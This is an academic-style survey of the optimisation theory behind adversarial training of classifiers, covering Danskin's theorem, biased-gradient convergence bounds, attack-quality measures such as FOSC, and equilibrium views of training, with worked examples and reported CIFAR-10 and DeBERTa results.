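| Step h | Slope at the first perturbation, ⟨h, u⟩ | Slope at the other, ⟨h, v⟩ | Slope of the robust loss |
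|---|---|---|---|
| Against u: (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 | +1 |
| Against v: (2, −1) | 1 | −5 | +1 |
| Against their average: (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Against (0, 1): (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Stepping against either gradient alone raises the robust loss at rate 1. Stepping against (0, 1) lowers it at rate 1.

The convex hull of u and v is the set of their weighted averages, here the line segment from (1, 1) to (−2, 1). The shortest vector in it is (0, 1) = ⅔(1, 1) + ⅓(−2, 1). In general, let s be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all maximisers. Then ⟨s, g⟩ ≥ ‖s‖² for every such gradient g, because otherwise moving from s a little way towards g would give a shorter vector. A step in the direction −s therefore lowers the robust loss at a rate of at least ‖s‖². If s is zero, as for |θ| at 0, no direction lowers the loss to first order.

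The plain average also works in this example, though not in every case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a related approach. It randomises the perturbation, as Dong and colleagues do, but draws it from a density proportional to a truncated version of the loss. The averaged gradient is then the gradient of a softer objective than R_adv.

### How much the error matters

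Under Danskin's conditions φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable at almost every θ. Where it is differentiable, all tied maximisers have the same gradient, and a small enough step against that gradient lowers the loss.

Near-ties can also make a gradient step raise the robust loss at realistic step sizes. Suppose the losses at the two perturbations in the table are the linear functions ⟨u, θ⟩ and ⟨v, θ⟩. At θ = (0.01, 0) they are 0.01 and −0.02, so the maximiser is unique. A step of size 0.01 against u lowers the robust loss from 0.01 to −0.01, but a step of size 0.1 raises it to 0.08. At the exact tie, θ = (0, 0), every step size raises it.

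Training may also approach a tie between perturbations. In a linear model with a maximum-norm budget, a feature with zero weight has no effect on the score, so all perturbations of that feature tie. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) treats such weights separately for this reason. Changing a zero weight by r subtracts an amount proportional to |r| from the robust margin, whatever the sign of r, so the loss has a kink at zero weight.

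There is evidence of many near-ties for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima PGD reached for the same image were about as far apart as random points in the budget. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°, and their losses were similar. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher also shows perturbations that stay apart when the attack starts from different points. But different perturbations need not have conflicting parameter gradients. Stepping against u raises the loss at another tied maximiser only if the gradient there has a negative inner product with u, and neither set of measurements includes those inner products.

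Even when single steps go the wrong way, a run of them can work. Start the linear example at (0, 0) with steps of size 0.1, and let an exact attack choose the first perturbation at the tie:

1. Stepping against u leads to (−0.1, −0.1) and raises the robust loss from 0 to 0.1.
2. The other perturbation is now worse, so the next step is against v. It leads to (0.1, −0.2) and lowers the loss to −0.1.
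3. The first perturbation is worse again. Stepping against u leads to (0, −0.3), where the loss is −0.3.

Three steps against the shortest vector, (0, 1), would end at the same point, because the attack has used u twice and v once, matching the weights ⅔ and ⅓.

There is a general reason for this when the loss is convex in θ, as in logistic regression. The gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, a fact that *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses in its training algorithm. A small enough step against a subgradient brings θ closer to every point with a lower loss, even if the loss rises on the way. The loss of a deep network is not convex in θ, so this argument doesn't apply there. In a batch, the slopes of the individual examples also average out, so a step that is bad for one image may be good for the batch.

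### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest-vector idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe the procedure in a version for text:

1. Run PGD on the whole batch M times from different starting points.
2. Compute the batch gradient for each run, which gives M vectors.
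3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted average of these vectors shortest.
4. Divide this average by its length and step against it.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the two-maximiser example. PGD may return points that are not maximisers, and their gradients don't belong in the hull. Batching adds another approximation, because each image's worst case could come from a different run. With 10 runs and 128 images, there are 10^128 ways to pick one perturbation per image, and DDi uses only 10 of them.

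Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better directions than PGD on a synthetic problem. On CIFAR-10, with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both common in image classifiers. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this result. Cevher says in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

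The normalisation in step 4 complicates the comparison further. Raina and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with TextFooler, which changes words in the review.

| Training | Gradient normalised | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 88.96 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.56 | 47.22 |
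| PGD | No | 88.24 | 19.92 |
| PGD | Yes | 88.59 | 58.02 |
| DDi | Yes | 87.90 | 56.54 |

Normalising the gradient helped PGD training as much as it helped DDi, and even ordinary training gained almost 30 points. Most of this robustness was illusory. Normalisation made the models extremely confident. For DDi, it raised average confidence on adversarial examples from 86.16% to 99.91%. At such confidence, a change in the input barely moves the predicted probability, so the attack can't find the changes that help. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the models' outputs to restore ordinary confidence, the advantage largely disappeared.

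This does not show that the CIFAR-10 gains had the same cause, because those experiments used images and a different attack. A fair test of the corrected direction would compare it with PGD training that also normalises the gradient.

### Attacks that maximise a different loss

Even an attack that exactly maximises the cross-entropy loss may miss a possible misclassification. Cevher gives an example with four classes, the first of which is correct. Suppose one perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, and another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first perturbation causes a misclassification, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 1.35 for the second. The attack therefore picks the second, and the model still classifies the input correctly.

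*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Cevher's talk, proposed an attack called BETA to avoid this. For each wrong class, BETA looks for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one. It keeps the most successful one, and training then minimises cross-entropy on the input perturbed in that way.

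The attack and the training now use different functions, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply. The chosen point may not maximise cross-entropy, and the movement term need not vanish even if the attack is exact. The gradient is generally biased relative to the cross-entropy version of R_adv.

This bias did no obvious harm in the CIFAR-10 results from Cevher's lecture. With 10-step attacks in training, the BETA model's accuracy under 10-step PGD was 45.67% at its best checkpoint and 45.39% at the end. The PGD-trained model's accuracy fell from 46.74% to 39.90%, the usual pattern of robust overfitting. Clean accuracy at the end was 85.30% for BETA and 83.21% for PGD.

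### Measuring the quality of an attack

In real training the attack is also inexact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal point can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. In the example with ℓ = θx′ − ½x′², this happens if the attack stays at x′ = 0, although the robust loss has a gradient of 2.

The true maximum is unknown, so one can't measure directly how far an attack falls short of it. Wang and colleagues proposed a substitute, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

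FOSC(x′) = max over ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ ε of ⟨x″ − x′, ∇_x ℓ(θ; x′, y)⟩.

This is the largest further increase in loss that the linear approximation at x′ predicts within the budget. In the maximum norm, it equals

ε‖∇_x ℓ‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, ∇_x ℓ⟩,

with both gradients taken at x′, so it costs one extra gradient at most. FOSC is never negative. It is zero if the gradient vanishes, or if every coordinate with a non-zero derivative has moved by ε in the direction of that derivative's sign.

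A low FOSC doesn't prove that the attack is strong. FOSC is zero at every local maximum, however poor, and even at a minimum inside the budget. It also shrinks with the gradient, so an overconfident model like those Raina and colleagues studied could have a low FOSC because its gradients have almost vanished.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network. They sorted adversarial test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, and both relationships were roughly linear. They also trained models with different PGD step sizes. The most robust models had FOSC values more concentrated near zero, while the loss distributions were almost the same across models.

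However, replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness. Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack on each image once its FOSC fell below a threshold, which they lowered from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 of 120 epochs. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 40.02% to 42.40%, and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. A larger gradient error early in training therefore did not make the model less robust.

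### From attack quality to gradient error

To turn FOSC into a bound on the gradient error, Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input: within the budget, it curves downward by at least μ in every direction. Let x* be the maximiser, and let x̂ be the point the attack returns, with FOSC(x̂) ≤ δ. (Here δ is a tolerance and not a perturbation.) Writing f for the loss as a function of the input, strong concavity gives

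f(x*) ≤ f(x̂) + ⟨∇f(x̂), x* − x̂⟩ − (μ/2)‖x* − x̂‖²,

f(x̂) ≤ f(x*) + ⟨∇f(x*), x̂ − x*⟩ − (μ/2)‖x* − x̂‖².

Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves

μ‖x* − x̂‖² ≤ ⟨∇f(x̂), x* − x̂⟩ + ⟨∇f(x*), x̂ − x*⟩.

The first inner product on the right is at most δ, by the definition of FOSC. The other is at most zero, because no allowed move away from a maximiser increases the loss to first order. Hence ‖x* − x̂‖ ≤ √(δ/μ). By the definition of L_θx, it follows that for every example

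‖∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂, y) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x*, y)‖ ≤ L_θx √(δ/μ).

Averaging over examples gives ‖a − r‖ ≤ L_θx √(δ/μ), with distances in the Euclidean norm. The bias of a mixed batch relative to R_α is therefore at most αL_θx√(δ/μ). Because of the square root, the attack's FOSC must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

If δ instead bounds the loss shortfall f(x*) − f(x̂), the second line alone gives ‖x* − x̂‖ ≤ √(2δ/μ), and the bound becomes L_θx√(2δ/μ).

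In the example with ℓ = θx′ − ½x′², both L_θx and μ are 1. The attack stops at x′ = 1 instead of x′ = 2, so the gradient error is 1. With a budget of 3, FOSC is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2, which gives a bound of 1.41 on the error. The loss is 0.5 below its maximum, and the bound based on this gap is exactly 1.

### How far real networks are from strong concavity

The assumption fails even for linear classifiers. Their logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x)) is convex in x, curving upward along θ and staying flat in every direction perpendicular to it. The assumption also fails for ReLU networks. Where no unit switches on or off, the network's outputs are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input. Every budget, however small, contains such regions, so no positive μ satisfies the assumption.

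Measurements by Mądry and colleagues also contradict the assumption of strong concavity. A strongly concave function has one maximum, and between any two points it lies above the straight line joining their values. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima, and the loss dipped in a convex curve between pairs of them.

Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues, where μ = γ − L if the network is smooth and γ exceeds L. The gradient bound then holds relative to the penalised loss rather than R_adv.

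The gradient error can also be bounded without strong concavity. Suppose the budget is in the maximum norm, and every partial derivative of the loss with respect to the input keeps its sign and has magnitude at least m throughout the budget. The maximiser x* is then a single corner, and moving from x̂ to that corner raises the loss by at least m‖x* − x̂‖. If the attack falls short by δ in loss, the gradient error is at most L_θxδ/m, without a square root. A linear classifier with no zero weights satisfies this condition, and FGSM finds the corner exactly. In a deep network, however, some derivatives may be close to zero or change sign within the budget.

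Mądry and colleagues give another argument for using local maxima. They restrict the attacker to a region around the point PGD found, small enough that this point is the worst one in it. If it is the only maximiser there, Danskin's theorem gives the correct gradient for the robust loss over that region. The step lowers the loss against the restricted attacker, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the budget. PGD also starts from random points, so the region, and with it the loss being minimised, may change each time the image comes up.

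As evidence that the method works anyway, Mądry and colleagues report that the adversarial training loss fell steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That loss is averaged over the points PGD found, so it estimates the loss on D_θ, which is only a lower bound on the robust loss.

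## Turning gradient bias into a convergence guarantee

A bound on the bias at one θ leaves open how close a whole run of biased steps gets to the minimum of the target loss. Ajalloeian and Stich answer this for any target f and any source of bias. They limit the bias b and the noise n as follows:

‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(θ)‖² + ζ², with 0 ≤ m < 1,

E‖n‖² ≤ M‖∇f(θ) + b(θ)‖² + σ².

The term with m covers bias that shrinks with the gradient, and ζ² covers bias that remains when the gradient is zero. M and σ² do the same for the noise.

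### One step with a biased gradient

Suppose f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance θ moves. A step of size η then gives

f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − η⟨∇f, g_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g_t‖².

Now average over the noise. The expectation of g_t is ∇f + b, and E‖g_t‖² is at most (M + 1)‖∇f + b‖² + σ². If η ≤ 1/((M + 1)L), the last term is at most (η/2)‖∇f + b‖² + (Lη²/2)σ². When we expand the square, the two terms in ⟨∇f, b⟩ cancel, which leaves

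E f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)‖b‖² + (Lη²/2)σ².

Noise aside, a step lowers f whenever the gradient is longer than the bias. Inserting the limit on b gives Ajalloeian and Stich's descent inequality,

E f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − (η/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)ζ² + (Lη²/2)σ².

Adding this up over T steps cancels the intermediate losses. Since f cannot fall below its minimum f*, the average of E‖∇f(θ_t)‖² over the run is at most

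2(f(θ_0) − f*) / ((1 − m)ηT) + Lησ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m).

More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but neither shrinks the third, which is the error floor. Training far beyond the point where the other terms match the floor gains little. If noise dominates, the number of steps needed to reach that point grows like σ²/ζ⁴, so halving ζ cuts the floor to a quarter but can take 16 times as many steps.

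A small gradient doesn't always mean a small loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition supplies the link by requiring ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2λ(f − f*) for some λ > 0, so that the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. Strongly convex functions satisfy it, and so do some non-convex ones. The descent inequality then becomes a contraction:

E f(θ_T) − f* ≤ (1 − ηλ(1 − m))^T (f(θ_0) − f*) + (ζ² + Lησ²) / (2λ(1 − m)).

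The floor on the loss is therefore ζ²/(2λ(1 − m)).

Neither floor can be lower in general. Ajalloeian and Stich consider a bias with a fixed direction and a squared length of exactly m‖∇f‖² + ζ². Training stops where the bias cancels the gradient. At that point ‖∇f‖² = m‖∇f‖² + ζ², so ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m). For example, if f is θ²/2 and the bias is a constant ζ, training stops at θ = −ζ, with squared gradient ζ² and loss ζ²/2.

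Without the PL condition, a biased method can diverge. In Ajalloeian and Stich's example, f(θ) is |θ| when |θ| > 1 and (θ² + 1)/2 otherwise, so its slope always lies between −1 and 1. A constant bias of −2 makes every gradient estimate negative, so θ increases by at least η at every step and the loss grows without limit. The theorem still holds because the squared gradient settles at 1, which is below the floor of 4.

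Mixed training with an exact attack has some protection against this. The attack never lowers the loss, so R(θ) ≤ R_α(θ), and the clean loss can't grow large as long as training keeps R_α(θ) small.

### The floor for mixed training

Take the clean loss R as the target. The bias of a mixed batch is α(a − c), and the Lipschitz bound on the gradient gap limits its length to αL_θxε. We can therefore set m = 0 and ζ = αL_θxε. The floor on the average squared clean gradient is

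α²L_θx²ε²,

and if R satisfies the PL condition, the floor on the excess clean loss is α²L_θx²ε²/(2λ). Halving either the adversarial share or the budget cuts both floors to a quarter. Choosing a positive m instead would not remove them, because at a minimum of R the clean gradient is zero and the adversarial gradient usually isn't.

This floor is on the distance from the clean target, and a run can reach it while minimising R_α exactly, because the clean gradient at a minimiser of R_α has the same norm as the bias. Relative to R_α, the bias is α(a − r). If the attack is exact and the worst perturbation is unique, this bias is zero, and the same theorem gives no floor, provided R_α is smooth. With the same attack but R_adv as the target, the floor is (1 − α)²L_θx²ε², which falls as α rises.

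How pessimistic is a bound based only on the length of the bias? Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare eight earlier models of biased gradients, including Ajalloeian and Stich's, and propose a weaker condition that covers all of them. It concerns direction:

⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ q‖∇f‖² − u, with q > 0 and u ≥ 0,

together with a limit on E‖g‖². Their floor, on the smallest expected squared gradient along the run, is u/q. For a bias that fits Ajalloeian and Stich's model, q = (1 − m)/2 and u = ζ²/2, so the floor is again ζ²/(1 − m). But the new condition also allows a bias longer than the gradient if it points the right way. Suppose every example is attacked and a = 3c. The bias is 2c, which no m below 1 can cover, yet every small step goes straight downhill on the clean loss. Here q = 3 and u = 0, so there is no floor.

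For a mixed batch, the inner product with the clean gradient is (1 − α)‖c‖² + α⟨c, a⟩. While ⟨c, a⟩ is positive, a step along the mixed gradient still reduces the clean loss to first order. The floor arises when the two gradients oppose each other, as they must at a minimum of R_α unless both vanish. The ExGrad measurements are consistent with this, since steps that raised the clean loss came mainly late in training. They are only indirect support, however, because ExGrad combines the gradients differently.

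### Theorems for inexact attacks

When the target is a worst-case loss, the gradient is biased because the attack does not fully maximize the loss. Sinha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each prove a convergence theorem for this case. Both assume that the gradients of ℓ with respect to θ and x are Lipschitz, that the gradient noise has variance at most σ², and that the step size is constant and proportional to 1/√T. In the table, Δ is the initial loss minus the minimum loss, L_xx bounds how fast ∇_x ℓ changes with x, and L is the smoothness constant of the target.

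| | Sinha and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Penalised loss, E_D[φ_γ] | Robust loss on the training set |
| Attack error δ | Shortfall in the penalised loss | Largest FOSC of any attacked example |
| Strong concavity in the input | γ − L_xx, from a high enough price γ | μ, by assumption |
| Part of the bound that shrinks | σ√(8LΔ/T) | 4σ√(LΔ/T) |
| Floor on the average squared gradient | 2L_θx²δ/(γ − L_xx) | 2L_θx²δ/μ |

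Both floors are consistent with the general theory. An attack whose loss is within δ of the maximum gives a gradient error of at most L_θx√(2δ/μ). Squaring this bound with μ = γ − L_xx gives exactly Sinha and colleagues' floor. For an attack with FOSC at most δ, the error is at most L_θx√(δ/μ), so the biased-gradient theorem gives a floor half as large as Wang and colleagues'.

The part of the bound that shrinks falls like 1/√T after T steps. Because it limits the squared gradient, halving the limit it places on the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps.

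Wang and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed δ, but their training method allows weak attacks early and tightens the threshold later. The descent inequality holds at each step separately, so the floor depends on the average of δ over the run. Under the PL condition, early errors matter even less, because the final bound multiplies a bias at step t by about (1 − ηλ)^{T−t}, which is tiny if many steps follow. This helps explain why weak early attacks did no harm in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but it doesn't explain why those attacks improved the final model.

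The theorem's δ can be larger than the threshold. PGD stops after 10 steps even if an image's FOSC is still well above the threshold, and δ has to cover the worst such image.

For real networks the greater difficulty is that strong concavity fails. A cruder bound holds without it. Any two inputs within the budget are at most 2ε apart, so ‖a − r‖ ≤ 2L_θxε for any attack, wherever R_adv is differentiable. The squared bias is therefore at most 4L_θx²ε². But this bound cannot go straight into the descent inequality, which also requires R_adv to be smooth, and strong concavity was used to establish that smoothness.

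### When the robust loss is not smooth

Strong concavity also makes the robust loss smooth. When θ moves a given distance, the worst perturbation moves at most L_xθ/μ times that distance, where L_xθ bounds how fast ∇_x ℓ changes with θ. The gradient of the robust loss therefore changes by at most L_θθ + L_θxL_xθ/μ times the distance, where L_θθ is the smoothness constant of ℓ in θ. This bound grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

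Without strong concavity, a tiny change in θ can make the worst perturbation jump from one side of the budget to the other. Liu and colleagues show what remains:

‖∇R_adv(θ₁) − ∇R_adv(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

For each example, changing θ from θ₁ to θ₂ while holding the perturbed input fixed gives the first term. Then replacing the worst input for θ₁ with the worst input for θ₂ gives the second, because the two inputs are at most 2ε apart. The second term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the gradient may jump even though the robust loss is continuous. A gradient with a bound of this form is called affine-Lipschitz.

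One of their illustrations has a single parameter θ, an input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). The robust loss is then ln(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). With ε = 0.6, its slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ passes zero. With ε = 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model's output doesn't depend on the input. This happens because the attacker can now push the input past zero.

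Write κ for the jump term 2εL_θx. Following the gradient along a step shows that the descent inequality for R_adv gains an extra term, κη‖g_t‖. The noise term is proportional to η², so small steps suppress it. The new term is proportional to η, just like the progress the step makes, and small steps don't help. With an exact gradient and a small step, the guaranteed decrease is about

η‖∇R_adv‖ (‖∇R_adv‖ − κ),

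so the guarantee runs out once the gradient is no longer than 2εL_θx.

Noise makes this worse. The average length of g_t can exceed the length of its average by as much as σ, so the extra term is at most κη(‖∇R_adv‖ + σ). Summing over a long run with small steps then limits the root-mean-square gradient to

κ + √(κ² + 2κσ).

When κ is much smaller than σ, this is roughly √(2κσ). The floor on the squared gradient is then proportional to ε instead of ε².

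Liu and colleagues get a different result because they approximate the average length of g_t by the length of the true gradient, which drops σ. Their theorem then states that, for k ≥ 2, the probability that a gradient late in training is longer than kεL_θx is at most 4/(k² − 2k + 4). However, the inequalities in their proof lead to a bound of 4/(k − 2)², which is below 1 only when k exceeds 4. At k = 10 this bound is 6.3%, close to the theorem's 4.8%.

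Liu and colleagues conclude that gradients in adversarial training do not vanish. An upper limit on the gradient doesn't rule out vanishing, so the evidence comes from their experiments. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they tracked the length of the batch gradient over the last 2,000 updates. It was close to zero after clean training and grew with the budget up to ε = 8/255. Some of this growth could come from sampling noise rather than jumps. A cleanly trained network fits nearly every training image, so the individual gradients almost vanish, whereas a network trained with a large budget still has a sizeable loss on many images. They also found sharper minima at larger budgets, as measured by the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. Sharper minima mean a larger L, which reduces the largest step the theory allows, 1/((M + 1)L).

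Training can succeed even when the gradient stays large. In the example with ε = 1.2, the slope near the minimum is about −0.1 on one side and 1.1 on the other, however close θ gets. Gradient descent with small steps moves back and forth within a short distance of the best value. The gradient's length is the wrong measure of convergence at a kink like this. The shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients is zero there, as it should be at a minimum.

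The jump term also describes the worst case, where every example switches its perturbation at the same θ. This happens for a linear classifier with a maximum-norm budget when a weight changes sign. In a network, different images may switch at different points, so the average gradient could be much smoother than any single image's gradient. For R_α the term is smaller, 2αεL_θx, because clean examples contribute no jump.

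*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) studies adversarial training spread over several agents, each with its own data. It assumes that every example has a unique worst perturbation for every model, which makes the robust loss differentiable and rules out actual jumps in the gradient. The gradient can still change arbitrarily steeply, so this analysis also has only an affine-Lipschitz bound. The jump term in that bound leaves the second derivatives without a common upper limit, so the proofs that worked for clean training need changes.

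For training with one shared model, Cao and colleagues show that the expected squared distance to a nearby local minimum falls to order η/B + ε^{7/4}, where η is the step size and B is the batch size. Smaller steps or larger batches shrink the first term but not the second, which they attribute to error in solving the inner maximisation. They place no restriction on the attack, so the second term applies to both weak and strong attacks.

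To describe how training escapes from such a minimum, they treat the second derivatives as constant, equal to their values there. This approximation requires ε to be at most of order η², so halving the learning rate η cuts the allowed budget ε to a quarter. In practice, the threat determines the budget, which stays fixed as the learning rate falls. Their theory predicts that agents that exchange models only with their neighbours end up in flatter minima than a single shared model would. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the prediction held for small budgets but not always for larger ones, so the restriction on ε seems to matter.

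### Training as a search for an equilibrium

So far the target has been a fixed function of θ, and the moving distribution has entered only through the bias. One can also start from the movement. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data they are later trained on, and measure how strongly the data react. The induced distribution has sensitivity s if

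W_1(D_θ, D_θ′) ≤ s‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

An equilibrium point θ̄ minimises the expected loss on D_θ̄, the distribution it induces itself. Retraining on that distribution would return the same θ̄.

Suppose we retrain repeatedly, each time minimising the loss completely on the distribution that the previous model induced. Let G(θ) be the result of retraining on D_θ, and let the loss be λ-strongly convex in θ. On D_θ the gradient is zero at G(θ), so by strong convexity its length at G(θ′) is at least λ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. On D_θ′ the gradient at G(θ′) is zero, and switching from D_θ′ to D_θ changes it by at most L_θx W_1(D_θ, D_θ′). Combining the two gives

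‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = sL_θx/λ.

If ρ < 1, there is exactly one equilibrium point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the conditions are needed. Retraining can fail to converge when ρ ≥ 1, and it can fail for any positive sensitivity if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and y always equals sθ. The equilibrium is θ = 0, but retraining from a positive θ never reaches it. A positive θ makes y positive, so the best response is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best response is θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two.

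Adversarial training doesn't retrain completely between attacks. It takes one gradient step, draws from the new distribution and takes another. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, treat this as biased gradient descent on the equilibrium problem, whose loss is

f̄(θ) = E_{D_θ̄}[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

The distribution in this problem is fixed at D_θ̄. Nobody can sample from it, because nobody knows θ̄ in advance. The available gradient comes from D_θ, and its bias relative to f̄ is at most

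L_θx W_1(D_θ, D_θ̄) ≤ sL_θx‖θ − θ̄‖ ≤ ρ‖∇f̄(θ)‖.

The last step uses strong convexity again. As θ approaches the equilibrium, the two distributions converge and the bias shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. In Ajalloeian and Stich's notation, m = ρ² and ζ = 0, so the shift in distribution does not by itself create an error floor.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao make this precise for small enough steps:

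E‖θ_{t+1} − θ̄‖² ≤ (1 − λ(1 − ρ)η + ½s²L_θx²η²) E‖θ_t − θ̄‖² + η²σ².

The noise is the only term that doesn't shrink with the distance, and decreasing the step size over time removes it. The moving data slows convergence, because the contraction weakens from λη to about λ(1 − ρ)η.

In their two-parameter example, the model uses squared loss to estimate the mean of its data, and that mean shifts with the parameters as ρ(θ₂, θ₁). The expected gradient is (θ₁ − ρθ₂, θ₂ − ρθ₁), and the equilibrium is the origin. If the data were fixed and centred at the origin, the gradient at the point (1, 1) would be (1, 1). Because the data shift, it is (1 − ρ, 1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, gradient descent moves toward the origin at half the speed it would on fixed data, and with ρ = 1.25 it moves away.

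An equilibrium is not always the best outcome, because a different θ might induce easier data and have a lower loss on them. In *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025) point out that resampling and retraining can miss such a θ because the procedure ignores how the distribution changes with θ. Their algorithm adds a term for that change, and for non-convex losses its average squared gradient falls like 1/√T, the usual rate for a fixed distribution. In Perdomo and colleagues' strongly convex setting, equilibrium points and optima are at most 2Ks/λ apart, where K is the largest slope of the loss with respect to the data.

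For an exact attack, this problem disappears. If θ̄ is an equilibrium point, then for every θ

R_adv(θ) ≥ E_{D_θ̄}[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] ≥ E_{D_θ̄}[ ℓ(θ̄; x, y) ] = R_adv(θ̄).

The first inequality holds because R_adv(θ) is the maximum over the distributions in the W_∞ ball, which include D_θ̄. The second is the definition of equilibrium, and the equality holds because the attack on θ̄ is exact. Every equilibrium point is therefore a global minimiser of the robust loss, even if the loss isn't convex. The final equality does not hold if the attack is inexact. The clean loss at θ̄ can still be far from its minimum.

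### Do attacks meet the sensitivity condition?

The penalised attack does. For Sinha and colleagues' scheme, s = L_xθ/(γ − L_xx), so ρ < 1 whenever

γ > L_xx + L_θxL_xθ/λ.

This requires a larger penalty on distance than strong concavity alone does, and therefore weaker attacks. The requirement comes from the equilibrium argument, not from the training itself. Sinha and colleagues' theorem works directly with the gradient of the penalised loss, so it needs neither ρ < 1 nor a loss that is convex in θ.

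The sensitivity s is harder to bound when the perturbation has a hard cap. For a linear classifier with a Euclidean budget, s is at most ε/θ_min, where θ_min is the minimum length of the weight vector. With a maximum-norm budget, s may have no finite bound. In the one-parameter classifier, the jump between θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 requires s ≥ 100ε, and the required s grows without limit as the step across zero shrinks. The sign function in PGD can cause the same problem in networks, whose losses also aren't strongly convex in θ. He et al. call a Lipschitz response the predominant assumption in this field, so most of the field's theorems don't cover the standard attack.

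A jump can prevent retraining from converging. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is (y − θ)², and y is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No equilibrium exists, and retraining alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that something similar happens in adversarial training itself. They take a linear classifier with a regularised hinge loss and a maximum-norm attack, and alternate between attacking the current classifier and retraining it completely on the attacked data. The features are independent given the label, and each has opposite means in the two classes. A feature is non-robust if the absolute value of its mean is no larger than the attack budget, so that the attacker can push the mean to zero or past it.

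If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, the attack pushes its mean to zero or below in the positive class, and the next classifier gives it a weight of zero or less. A negative weight becomes non-negative in the same way. When there are many non-robust features and the regularisation is strong enough, every classifier in the sequence puts a substantial share of its weight on them, so the weights never converge.

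Yet the game between attacker and classifier has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria share the same classifier, which gives the non-robust features zero weight. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, which makes the feature useless without reversing it. Because the classifier gives the feature zero weight, this shift is as good for the attacker as any other. The standard attack, which uses its full budget, never produces this shift.

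In experiments on synthetic data, the weights from alternating training kept fluctuating, and the resulting classifier had perfect accuracy on clean data but zero robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues also inserted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised it directly, which amounts to minimising R_adv. The weights were then stable, and the classifier did not rely on non-robust features. They prove that this lack of reliance holds for this class of problems.

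How much of this applies to ordinary adversarial training depends on how far the model moves between attacks. Consider one feature x with mean 0.01y, a budget of 0.02 and the loss ½w² − wyx, where w is the weight. The loss is smooth and strongly convex, so only the sensitivity condition fails. The attack changes the mean to −0.01y when w is positive and to 0.03y when w is negative. Retraining completely after each attack therefore makes w alternate between −0.01 and 0.03. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and a fresh attack at every step keeps w between −0.001 and 0.003 in the long run. A step size of 0.01 makes this range ten times narrower, and as the step size shrinks further, the range closes in on zero, the minimiser of the robust loss.

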